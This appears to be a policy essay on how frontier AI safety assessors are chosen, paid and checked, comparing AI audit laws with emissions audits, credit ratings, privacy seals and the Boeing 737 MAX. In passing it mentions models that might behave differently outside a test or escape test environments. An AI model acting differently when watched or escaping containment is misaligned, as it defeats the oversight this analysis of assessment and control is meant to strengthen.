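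Applying the experiment to AI is harder still. A second team can measure a chimney again and expect roughly the same answer. It can repeat an AI assessor's tests too, but it can't re-measure a judgement that the yearly risk of mass deaths is acceptably low. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, while only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, so a developer would soon know all the possible assessors. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment does not show how companies would react to a levy.

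### Competing testers and a hip that did not exist

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett and three co-authors, analysed about 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Competitors weren't distributed at random, so other differences between areas could explain part of this pattern, and a high pass rate doesn't show which passes were improper. The state limited what garages could charge, and Bennett and his co-authors argue that competition encourages leniency especially when firms can't compete freely on price. If they are right, an AI regulator that fixed assessors' fees but let developers keep choosing their assessors could make leniency worse.

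In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as a manufacturer and sought approval from European certifiers for a hip implant that did not exist. Its invented design resembled a metal hip that had already harmed patients, but some of the certifiers were willing to help it towards approval. The investigation showed that a manufacturer willing to shop around could find a sympathetic certifier. That was a serious weakness in the European system, where one certificate gave access to the whole market. The investigation can't show how common such leniency was, because the reporters approached only some of Europe's certifiers. It also can't show that the implant would have reached patients, since there was no factory to inspect.

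### Who selects and pays in American AI rules

In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, becoming the first American state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. From January 2028 a developer must retain an independent auditor every year, which ordinarily means the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Skadden. According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, adds that the auditor must get unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.

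According to DLA Piper (2026), which quotes the statute, the audit covers compliance only with the section on developers' frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Skadden describes it more broadly, as an audit of compliance with the act's obligations. Under the narrower reading, a developer with a weak framework could follow it faithfully and get a clean audit.

California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to use one. From 2029, only auditors registered with the state may sell or conduct audits of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from assessing their own work or having interests likely to impair their independence. "Reasonable compensation" for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest. The act does not specify who selects the auditor, so the company presumably will.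 It lets the audited company pay, as SB 813 does for IVOs.

The register will contain what auditors say about themselves, including their certifications and a description of up to 500 words. An auditor's staff must collectively be competent, but applicants don't have to pass a test to register. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor after giving it a chance to fix the problem. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could accept a job with a client soon after giving it a favourable report.

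Even a register this modest may be expensive. The agency that will run it estimated that the 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 40 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $125,000 to $250,000 a year. Fees that high could keep out small research groups with the right expertise.

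The external auditor in the White House accord of 29 September 2026 would be even less independent of the developer, which finds the auditor and presumably pays it. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page agreement with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. National Law Review notes that the accord is voluntary, does not define independence and does not require anyone to publish an audit.

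The safeguards in these schemes look a lot like those Gujarat had before the experiment, when auditors already needed qualifications and could lose their certification. AI assessors may be more honest, because frontier models get far more public attention than textile plants and Illinois requires publication. But none of the three schemes requires anyone to repeat a sample of the assessors' tests, so it would be hard to tell whether they are.

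### The FRONTIER Act

The proposed federal law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), goes further. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and it was still pending in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements, including those in Illinois's law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

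The bill has different rules for two groups of developers. Large developers, those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and had revenue above $50 million, would need an annual audit to check whether they follow their own frameworks. The developer would select the auditor and could pay it, but could not make the payment depend on the result. Neither could have a financial interest in the other.

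Very large developers, with at least $10 billion of such spending and revenue above $5 billion, would also have to retain an IVO licensed by a new Commerce Department official. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, so its work would be much closer to reviewing a safety case. The developer would again choose the IVO. The bill doesn't specify who pays, although "retain" suggests the developer would, and it leaves rules on conflicts of interest to the new official.

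The IVO would report at least every six months, and would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. That should make it harder for a developer to negotiate changes to a finished report before officials see it. The new official could also order extra assessments to reproduce or validate earlier findings. This is the closest any of the American schemes comes to Gujarat's re-checks, but the bill does not require a different IVO to do the extra assessments.

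An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. This gives the IVO a good reason to be thorough. It may also encourage the IVO to protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make it hard for officials to pick out the serious ones.

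People harmed in a catastrophe could rarely sue the IVO. The bill makes licensed IVOs immune unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury, and an injured person would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. TÜV Rheinland, which a French court found negligent over PIP's breast implants, would probably have escaped liability under such a rule. One argument for the immunity is that a small organisation may refuse to assess frontier models if one lawsuit could destroy it. But a merely careless IVO would then risk only its licence and reputation, and would pay nothing to the victims.

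### Should assessors compete?

The FRONTIER Act draws on "regulatory markets", an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described in 2023. Under this model, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which can impose penalties. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, promotes a milder, voluntary version like the one in that bill's 2025 text. In July Fathom (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers.

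Supporters of these markets argue, as supporters of SB 813 did, that specialists can keep standards up to date better than officials can. Competition also gives assessors a reason to develop better tests, and the government can withdraw the licences of those that do badly.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Scholl doubts that outside assessors would compete on quality. Developers want quick and cheap verification, and their customers may not object to a lenient assessor, because outsiders would bear much of the harm. Scholl does not expect penalties to change this. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, its accountants faced a fine of just $745,000. Assigning assessors at random would stop developers from shopping for leniency, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that was supposed to produce better tests.

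A regulator can reduce this dilemma by rewarding assessors for accuracy. In Gujarat, auditors could not compete for clients, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. An AI regulator could similarly give more work to assessors whose results hold up when re-checked, or pay a bonus to one that finds a serious fault others missed. Assessors would then compete to satisfy the regulator. The regulator would need to be able to tell which of them was right, which is feasible for test results but much harder for an overall judgement about catastrophic risk.

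Weil, a law professor affiliated with the Institute for Law & AI, raises a different objection to IVOs in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). He argues that a government able to tell which IVOs are too lenient would need much the same expertise as the IVOs, and would then have less reason to outsource the work. He is right that licensing doesn't solve a shortage of experts. However, checking a sample of assessments takes fewer people than doing them all, and the government can hire outsiders for the checks, as the Gujarat researchers did. The FRONTIER Act would also let expert panels advise on granting and revoking licences.

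### Insurers as assessors

Weil instead proposes requiring frontier developers to buy liability insurance and letting the insurers assess them. An insurer that underestimates the risk pays more in claims than it expected, and one that overestimates it loses the client to a competitor. Insurers could hire the same specialists as an IVO and make cover conditional on the developer fixing faults. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay claims.

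Weil's main examples are Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical products, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Fire insurers backed UL's creation in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests. Weil argues that this works, despite the apparent conflict of interest, because the people who buy the products are also the people a faulty one might hurt, so they want strict tests. Frontier AI can harm people who never chose to use it, as happened to Hugging Face in July. Car insurance is a closer comparison because insurers pay when their customers' cars hit someone. The institute they fund therefore rates how well cars avoid pedestrians.

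The proposal's weakness is that an insurer can also be judgment-proof. Suppose it can pay at most 10 billion, and each year there is a 2% chance of an accident costing 5 billion and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe costing 1,000 billion. The insurer would bear all of the accident's expected cost of 100 million, but only 10 million of the catastrophe's expected cost of 1,000 million. If extra testing cost 20 million and halved the risk of catastrophe, it would save society 500 million but the insurer only 5 million, so the insurer would not pay for it.

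Weil acknowledges this problem. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and would keep public oversight of the risks that insurance can't cover. He also argues that many precautions reduce both kinds of risk. If the extra testing in the example also halved the risk of the smaller accident, the insurer would save another 50 million and would pay for the testing. This argument is fairly convincing for measures that keep models from escaping their test environments, since they could prevent small breaches as well as large ones. It is weaker for safeguards against biological weapons, since those safeguards might not prevent any ordinary claims.

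Insurance also creates moral hazard, because a developer with cover pays for less of the harm it causes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers reduce harm by enough to outweigh this effect. They can try to do so by charging riskier clients more, leaving them to pay part of each loss, monitoring them and refusing cover. But critics have documented insurers underpricing risks to win market share, and even encouraging clients to tick boxes or hide information. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the subject but did not fund the research.)

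Trout concludes that insurance works best as regulation for catastrophic accidents that mainly harm people other than the customer, because market pressure does least to prevent them. He would require developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover the few major developers, ideally as a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. He would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because the company would then be paying its own claims.

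Weil relies on competition between insurers and concentrates on harms they can afford to pay for, while Trout wants one insurer and concentrates on catastrophes. A single insurer can't lose a client to a more lenient rival. In a mutual, each developer would also help pay for the others' accidents, and so would want them to be careful. But the developers would own the organisation that assesses them, and they might all prefer less demanding rules. Even the combined resources of a few developers would not cover the worst catastrophes.

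Weil thinks Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to add insurance. The amendment would also have to deal with the immunity clause, because an insurer acting as a licensed IVO might otherwise use the clause to resist the claims it was supposed to pay.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What the assessor gains or loses | Main cost | Expertise the government needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays, as in Illinois | Keeps clients by being lenient, but risks its reputation | Assessment fees | Enough to understand the reports |
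| Developer chooses a government-licensed IVO, as in the FRONTIER Act | Keeps clients by being lenient, but risks its licence | Fees and licensing staff | Enough to recognise bad assessments and defend a decision to revoke a licence |
| Regulator assigns assessors, pays fixed fees and re-checks a sample, as in Gujarat | Earns more if its findings survive a re-check | Full-price assessments and repeat tests | Enough to set fees, assign suitable assessors and organise re-checks |
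| Insurer assesses under compulsory cover | Pays for harm it fails to prevent, up to the limit of its capital or the policy | Premiums | Ordinary insurance supervision, plus technical expertise on catastrophes |

Only the Gujarat design has been tested in a randomised trial that measured both the assessors' honesty and the behaviour of the companies they assessed. It is probably the best design to copy for checking test results, despite the differences between chimneys and AI models. Compulsory insurance could complement it by making someone other than the developer attend to ordinary accidents. Even with both, regulators would still need officials who can judge the argument themselves where catastrophes are concerned.

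Finding qualified assessors will probably be harder than paying for them. A developer covered by the FRONTIER Act's strictest rules would have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, and 0.1% of that would buy $10 million of assessment. But in Krywko's article, Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. An assessor that meets this standard will have to compete for many of the same people with developers, who can pay them more.

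A regulator with few experts could start by letting developers choose their main assessor and having a second assessor, picked at random, repeat a sample of the tests. Re-checks alone would be weaker than Gujarat's full set of measures, because developers could still favour lenient assessors. They would work better if assessors could lose their licences for failing them. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could already order the repeat tests, so they would mainly need a rule barring the original IVO from carrying them out.

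## Writing certificates and ratings into the rules

A certificate that no law mentions is worth only what people can learn from it, and developers will stop paying an assessor once customers realise that its reports are useless. A law can change this by requiring the certificate or attaching a benefit to it, such as a better position in court. Developers then have a reason to buy it even if nobody learns anything from it. Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, called this kind of value a regulatory licence. He was writing about bond ratings, which American regulators had been writing into their rules since the 1930s.

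### How bond ratings became a licence

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The safest bonds get AAA (Aaa at Moody's), and bonds below BBB (Baa at Moody's) count as speculative, or "junk". John Moody published the first ratings, of railroad bonds, in 1909, and investors paid for them by buying his manuals. The early ratings were informative. Partnoy cites a study which found that 10% of the debt Moody's rated Aaa defaulted between 1900 and 1943, compared with more than 40% of the debt rated Ba, the highest speculative grade.

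In 1936 federal regulators barred banks from holding bonds that the recognised rating manuals classed as speculative. Regulators of insurers and pension funds later adopted similar rules. *The Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2012) quotes one that stopped state savings associations from buying or keeping corporate debt below investment grade. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied brokers' capital requirements to ratings, so it had to decide whose ratings counted. It created a list of designated agencies, starting with Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. It later added a few others, but after mergers only the original three were left at the end of 2000. During the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued bonds instead of the investors who bought them.

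Partnoy noticed that the agencies prospered even as their ratings became less informative. They often downgraded a borrower only after the bad news about it was public. He argued that they were increasingly selling borrowers access to investors whom the rules would otherwise have kept away, whereas the usual explanation for their success was that investors trusted them. Thomas McGuire, an executive at Moody's, had told an SEC conference in 1995 that regulators' use of ratings had given his own industry a "chronic sickness".

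*Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* compares companies rated before the SEC's 1975 decision with companies rated after it. Among companies with the same rating, those rated afterwards were more likely to default. Those that started at Baa, the lowest investment grade, were 19% more likely to fall to speculative grade. The rules made a generous rating most valuable at that boundary, so the result fits Partnoy's theory well. But the agencies changed who paid them in the same decade, which could also have made them more generous.

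### The downgrades of 2007 and 2008

In the 2000s, banks pooled large numbers of home loans and sold securities backed by the borrowers' payments. They divided each pool into layers. The safest layer had first claim on the payments, and rating agencies usually rated it AAA. Banks also had a reason to want that rating for securities they held. Under American capital rules from 2001, a bank with $100 million of home loans generally needed $4 million of capital to absorb losses, but only $1.6 million if it instead held the same amount of AAA-rated securities backed by similar loans.

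Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating, AAA, to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of them. The economists Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found that in 2007 and 2008 Moody's downgraded more than 36,000 layers, or tranches, of securities backed by loans of all kinds. Almost a third of those tranches had been rated AAA.

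The regulatory licence can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary corporate bonds had similar legal privileges and their ratings held up much better. The agencies had decades of data on companies, while their mortgage models relied heavily on years when American house prices kept rising. Mortgage securities were also much more complex, which gave issuers more to gain from choosing among ratings.

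### Shopping among honest raters

In 2009 the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp published a model in which ratings become inflated even though every rater is honest. Each rater makes an unbiased estimate with some error. The issuer collects several estimates and publishes only the highest, and investors do not account for the unpublished ones.

Suppose a security is worth 100, and each of two honest raters is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate it by 2. The issuer publishes only the highest estimate. At least one rater overestimates three times out of four, so the published estimate averages 101. If the security is so complex that each rater is off by 20, the average rises to 110, and adding a third honest rater raises it to 115. Issuers therefore gain most from shopping for ratings when products are complex, and more competition among raters makes the inflation worse.

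A developer that consults several assessors and reports only the most favorable opinion is doing much the same thing as one that runs a test five times and reports the best result. AI safety cases probably resemble mortgage securities more than railroad bonds in how much room they leave for disagreement. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a model would behave differently outside a test.

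### When passing everything pays

A rule that rewards good ratings can corrupt them even when every investor understands what is happening, whereas shopping for ratings works only on investors who overlook it.

Suppose a rater receives ten products, half of them good, and investigating each one costs the rater 1. Each pass earns the rater B, which the issuer pays because a rule rewards products that have passed. If buyers trust the rater to investigate, each pass earns another 4. A strict rater passes the five good products and earns 5 × (B + 4) − 10, or 5B + 10. A rater that passes everything without investigating spends nothing, but loses the buyers' trust and earns 10B.

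| Reward from the rule (B) | Strict rater earns | Rater that passes everything earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 25 | 30 |
| 5 | 35 | 50 |

When B is above 2, the rater gains by not investigating. Buyers know that the pass is meaningless and pay nothing extra for it, but they still need it to comply with the rule or to get whatever benefit the rule attaches to it.

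Below that point, the rater's reputation protects buyers, but less so as B rises. Suppose buyers take a year to notice that a strict rater has stopped investigating. With no reward from the rule, the rater earns 40 in that year instead of 10, then loses 10 in every later year, so its gain is gone after three more years. With B at 1, it earns 50 instead of 15 in the first year, then loses only 5 a year, so its gain lasts seven more years. A manager who expects to change jobs in five years might therefore stop investigating with B at 1, but not with no reward.

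Opp, Opp and Harris (2013), in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, develop a fuller model and reach a similar conclusion. If the advantage that rules give to highly rated securities is large enough, the rater stops gathering information and only helps issuers get round the rules. A smaller advantage always increases the number of high ratings but can make them either more or less informative.

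Rewarding a rater for each product it passes can make its ratings better or worse, depending on how many of the products are good. Suppose a rater of 100 products can choose between a quick check, which is wrong 20% of the time, and a thorough one that is always right. If 80 of the products are good, the quick check passes 68 (64 good and 4 bad) and the thorough one passes 80, so the reward favours the thorough check. If only 20 are good, the quick check passes 32 and the thorough one passes 20, so the reward favours the quick check. Rules that reward certificates are therefore most dangerous where many applicants ought to fail.

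### Taking the ratings out again

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010, gave every federal agency a year to review its regulations for references to credit ratings. Agencies then had to replace those references with whatever standard of creditworthiness they considered appropriate.

Bank regulators kept the phrase "investment grade" but changed its meaning. Since 2013, a national bank has had to judge for itself whether an issuer has adequate capacity to meet its commitments for the life of the security. It may consult ratings but may not rely on them alone. Regulators also introduced a formula for the capital that banks hold against pooled loans. The formula is based on how many of the loans are in arrears and how much loss the lower layers can absorb. The SEC now expects money market funds to decide for themselves that a security carries minimal credit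 risk.

Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, judged the reform a failure. Some regulations still referred to ratings, and regulated institutions still followed ratings mechanically even where they no longer had to. The SEC's new Office of Credit Ratings found many faults in its annual inspections but did not name the agencies responsible, so their reputations did not suffer. He calls regulatory licences "sticky" and warns policymakers in other fields who are thinking of deferring to private organisations.

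Dodd-Frank also tried to make rating agencies liable for the ratings that appeared in prospectuses. The large agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required prospectuses for many asset-backed securities to include ratings, so companies could not sell those securities to the public. Within days, SEC staff agreed not to enforce the requirement. The SEC had made its rules so dependent on the agencies that it could not hold them liable without stopping the market for these securities.

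Section 939A binds only federal agencies, so states could keep using ratings to regulate insurers. For mortgage securities, however, they replaced ratings with loss estimates commissioned from the investment firms PIMCO and BlackRock. Bo Becker and Marcus Opp found in 2013 that the new estimates avoided many of the faults of ratings. But the states had also weakened the rule that used the estimates, and by 2012 insurers needed only about a fifth of the capital that the old system would have required. Anyone replacing certificates in a rule should check that the new standard is at least as strict, since the industry will be willing to help draft a weaker one.

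Ratings still count for most of insurers' other investments, including loans that never trade on a public market. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, warned that smaller agencies might have commercial reasons to rate such loans generously. Since January 2026, analysts at the state insurance regulators' association have been able to challenge a rating that differs from their own assessment by at least three steps. This seems better than following the ratings or ignoring them, provided the association has enough analysts to use its power.

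Regulators relied on ratings because these were cheap and easy to compare, and because officials had neither the time nor the skill to judge thousands of bonds. Letting banks judge bonds themselves is tolerable because a bank that misjudges one loses its own money. The same approach would make little sense for a safety case, because the developer would be judging a risk that falls mostly on other people.

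### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

A certificate can attract bad applicants even if no rule requires it. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, studied TRUSTe, an American organisation whose seal indicated that a website met certain privacy standards. He found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

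In the conference version, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), Edelman compared TRUSTe's membership list with ratings of about half a million popular sites by a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites automatically, gave each one a different e-mail address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the programs it found to check them for spyware. Of 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were rated untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. The gap was smaller but still significant among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail the tests.

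The seal became less reliable over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were sites that SiteAdvisor later considered untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. Edelman had to assume that sites had not changed their behaviour in the meantime. He suggests that users learned slowly, so the first members' good reputation made the seal valuable to worse sites that joined later.

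TRUSTe relied largely on what sites reported about themselves and charged them up to $7,999 a year. It resolved 3,416 complaints without requiring any member to change anything. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. That does not contradict Edelman's result, because a certifier that attracts many bad sites can turn some away and still end up with worse members than average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe did not regulate, such as how much e-mail a site sent. The seal may have been accurate about privacy policies but a poor guide to everything else. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

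Only three of the 287 sites with a competing privacy seal, BBBOnLine's, were untrustworthy. That sample is too small to prove that sites with the seal were more trustworthy than average, but they were clearly no less trustworthy. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail than TRUSTe did, which led to a backlog. Its seal remained uncommon while TRUSTe's spread, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

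The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, had endorsed such seals in 1999 as an alternative to regulating online privacy. The FTC (2015) issued an order against TRUSTe after alleging that it had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews of its members between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each allegedly skipped review, without admitting wrongdoing (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014).

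### How far AI resembles the bond market

Scholl argues that IVOs would repeat the failure of the rating agencies, which also had government approval. A bank that disliked one agency's opinion could take its product to another, so an agency that refused to give a favorable rating would have lost business immediately. The penalties for lenient ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

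American AI laws so far give certificates little value, although the first version of SB 813 would have given them a great deal. If a law barred release without a favourable IVO report, that report would be worth as much as the release itself. A single amendment could therefore create a larger regulatory licence than the one bond ratings acquired over decades.

Harm to outsiders makes the problem worse than it was for bonds, because customers who would not be harmed have less reason to pay for strict assessment. If buyers in the rater example would pay only 2 extra for a trustworthy pass, instead of 4, a strict rater would only break even when B is zero, and any reward from a rule would make passing everything more profitable.

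Partnoy wanted regulators to replace ratings with credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for holding a risky bond, because spreads react quickly to news. No comparable market price exists for the risk that a model causes mass deaths. Premiums under compulsory insurance might eventually come closest, but they would leave out any losses too large for the insurer to pay. Bonds also default often enough for researchers to check the agencies' ratings, but an AI assessor could be far too lenient for many years without a catastrophe to show it.

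Because there are few AI developers, an assessor might have only four clients and lose a quarter of its income if one left. It would therefore have more reason to please each client than an agency with thousands. But a regulator may also see only a few frontier models a year, so a modest team could read every safety case properly, whereas no official could have reviewed 30 new mortgage securities every working day. This is probably the most important difference in AI's favour, because it removes the main excuse for treating a certificate as a substitute for review.

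Having few assessors limits developers' ability to shop for a lenient one, but it makes a bad assessor hard to remove. If a law requires a certificate and only three organisations can issue one, suspending one of them may delay several developers at once. The three could also refuse to work under stricter liability, as the rating agencies did in 2010.

Outsiders can examine released models more easily than they could examine pools of mortgages. Researchers can test a model themselves, and millions of users will try things that the assessor did not. If a model is wrongly certified as refusing dangerous requests, they may discover the error within a week of its release. Outside scrutiny helps much less with models that developers use only internally, or with faults that show up once in a million uses.

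### Drafting a rule that mentions certificates

Under the safest rule, a certificate is one piece of evidence and the regulator makes the decision. The regulator's own review can keep assessors honest even if it is imperfect. Suppose B is 3 in the rater example, so that passing everything earns 30 and strictness earns 25. If the regulator reviews each product itself and catches half the bad ones before they receive the reward, the careless rater's income falls to 22.5 and strictness pays better. In general, catching half the bad products doubles the reward at which a rater stops investigating, from 2 to 4.

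Institutions can formally meet a duty to exercise judgement without exercising it, as Partnoy found with those that kept following ratings. A law could require officials who accept a safety case to give reasons that support the decision without relying on the certificate, because officials who can't give such reasons have not reviewed the case.

Requiring a second certificate helps only if the developer cannot hide any others it sought. International bank capital rules have long required a bank with two different ratings for the same investment to use the worse one. If two raters independently assess a product worth 100, and each is equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low, the lower rating will average 90, so errors lean towards caution. An AI rule could also require using the worse assessment, and make the developer name every assessor it approached, including those it dismissed before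 they finished.

Two assessors can make the same mistake. Many mortgage securities had AAA ratings from more than one agency, and all the agencies had underestimated how far house prices could fall. So a regulator gains more from a different kind of evidence than from a second assessor's opinion. It might compare an assessor's report on a developer's monitoring with the developer's incident logs, or run a few tests itself.

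Certificates should also expire unless the assessor renews them. TRUSTe's members kept their seals even when TRUSTe skipped their annual reviews, so neither side had a reason to complain. If a missed review means losing the certificate, the developer will insist on having the review done. A material change to the model should also end the certificate, and Connecticut's pilot partly provides for this by requiring reassessment.

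The legal privilege attached to the certificate also needs an expiry date. Credit ratings stayed in American rules for more than 70 years before Congress ordered their removal, and by then banks, insurers and fund managers had built their procedures around them. Connecticut's pilot ends in March 2031, so lawmakers will have to vote again to keep its benefits for certified developers.

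## Keeping the ability to refuse

A regulator's own review can keep developers and assessors honest only if they believe it might end in a refusal. Suppose 20 out of every 100 safety cases hide a serious flaw. A regulator that refuses three-quarters of the flawed cases and a tenth of the sound ones accepts 77 cases, of which 5, or about 6%, are flawed. If the regulator accepts everything, 20% of the accepted cases are flawed, and nobody learns anything from its acceptance. Refusing half of all cases by tossing a coin would also leave the figure at 20% on average. So refusals have to be possible, and they have to depend on how good the case is.

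### What it takes to refuse

To refuse a case, a regulator has to tell a developer that its engineers are wrong and hold that position when they reply. Few people can do this for frontier AI, and many of them already work for developers. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, attracted by pay that universities cannot match.

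Staff also need time, and a legal deadline can leave them too little. In 1960 an American company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. That September the firm William S. Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Merrell contacted the agency dozens of times to press for approval. Late in 1961 doctors linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Congress abolished automatic approval the following year. An AI statute that treats a regulator's silence as acceptance would make refusal depend on having a reviewer as persistent as Kelsey.

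Deadlines may do some damage even when silence doesn't count as approval. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors found that drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed this, using the agency's own data.

A regulator that has stated its criteria in advance can refuse a safety case without seeming arbitrary, and will find it harder to talk itself into accepting a weak one. It also needs the legal power to stop the activity, or the developer can ignore the refusal.

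Finally, someone has to be willing to accept the consequences of delay. Customers and investors complain about a refusal immediately, while the harm from a wrong acceptance may come years later or never, and the state is usually immune from lawsuits over it. Drug regulators often lean toward delay instead, because they learned from thalidomide that a harmful approval is worse for an agency than a slow one, but AI regulators have no comparable history yet.

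### The commitment problem

Refusing also gets harder as a project advances. Suppose a developer could remove a flaw before training at a cost of 10 million. Removing it after training would cost 80 million, because the developer would have to retrain the model and delay its release. Leaving the flaw in would cause an expected 50 million of harm to outsiders. A regulator that compares costs and benefits before training will insist on the repair. If it first sees the safety case a week before launch, the same comparison will lead it to accept the flaw. The developer can foresee this, so it doesn't make the repair before training.

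Each decision looks reasonable when the regulator makes it, but outsiders suffer 50 million of harm that 10 million would have prevented. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the same problem in 1977, using the example of houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, but people build anyway because they know it will protect the houses with dams once there are enough of them.

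Developers can make the problem worse by announcing a release date or signing contracts that depend on one. A refusal in launch week would then disappoint thousands of customers as well as the developer.

The developer can have reason to make the early repair even if refusal isn't certain. If a refusal would cost it 80 million, the repair is worthwhile whenever the chance of refusal is above one in eight. But a regulator that considers only the costs of the current case will never refuse in this example. To be willing to refuse, it has to care about its reputation with developers who will return with their next models, or follow a rule that disregards costs the developer could have avoided by acting earlier.

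When there is a risk of mass deaths, refusal should usually be the better choice, even at the last minute. But officials rarely know how probable those deaths are, and an expensive delay gives them a strong motive to believe a low estimate.

### How the FAA came to depend on Boeing

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator with full legal power to refuse depends on the manufacturer for its information. Boeing launched the aircraft in August 2011, eight months after Airbus announced a more efficient version of its rival A320. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without training in a simulator. It agreed to take $1 million off the price of each aircraft sold to Southwest Airlines if the pilots needed simulator training.

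The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The original version acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail surface by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could repeatedly move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees based on a single sensor.

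The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected employees of manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had just over 40. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work included approving the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

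Boeing's early briefings described MCAS as a change to an existing system that would rarely activate, so the FAA did not examine it closely. Boeing never sent the FAA certification documents explaining the 2016 expansion of MCAS. FAA test pilots knew about the expansion, but key certification engineers and the officials who set training requirements told the inspector general they had not known. Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would react within four seconds if MCAS activated wrongly. Boeing did not tell the FAA that in a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic.

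In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. That November, after seeing MCAS act at low speed in a simulator, he wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022.

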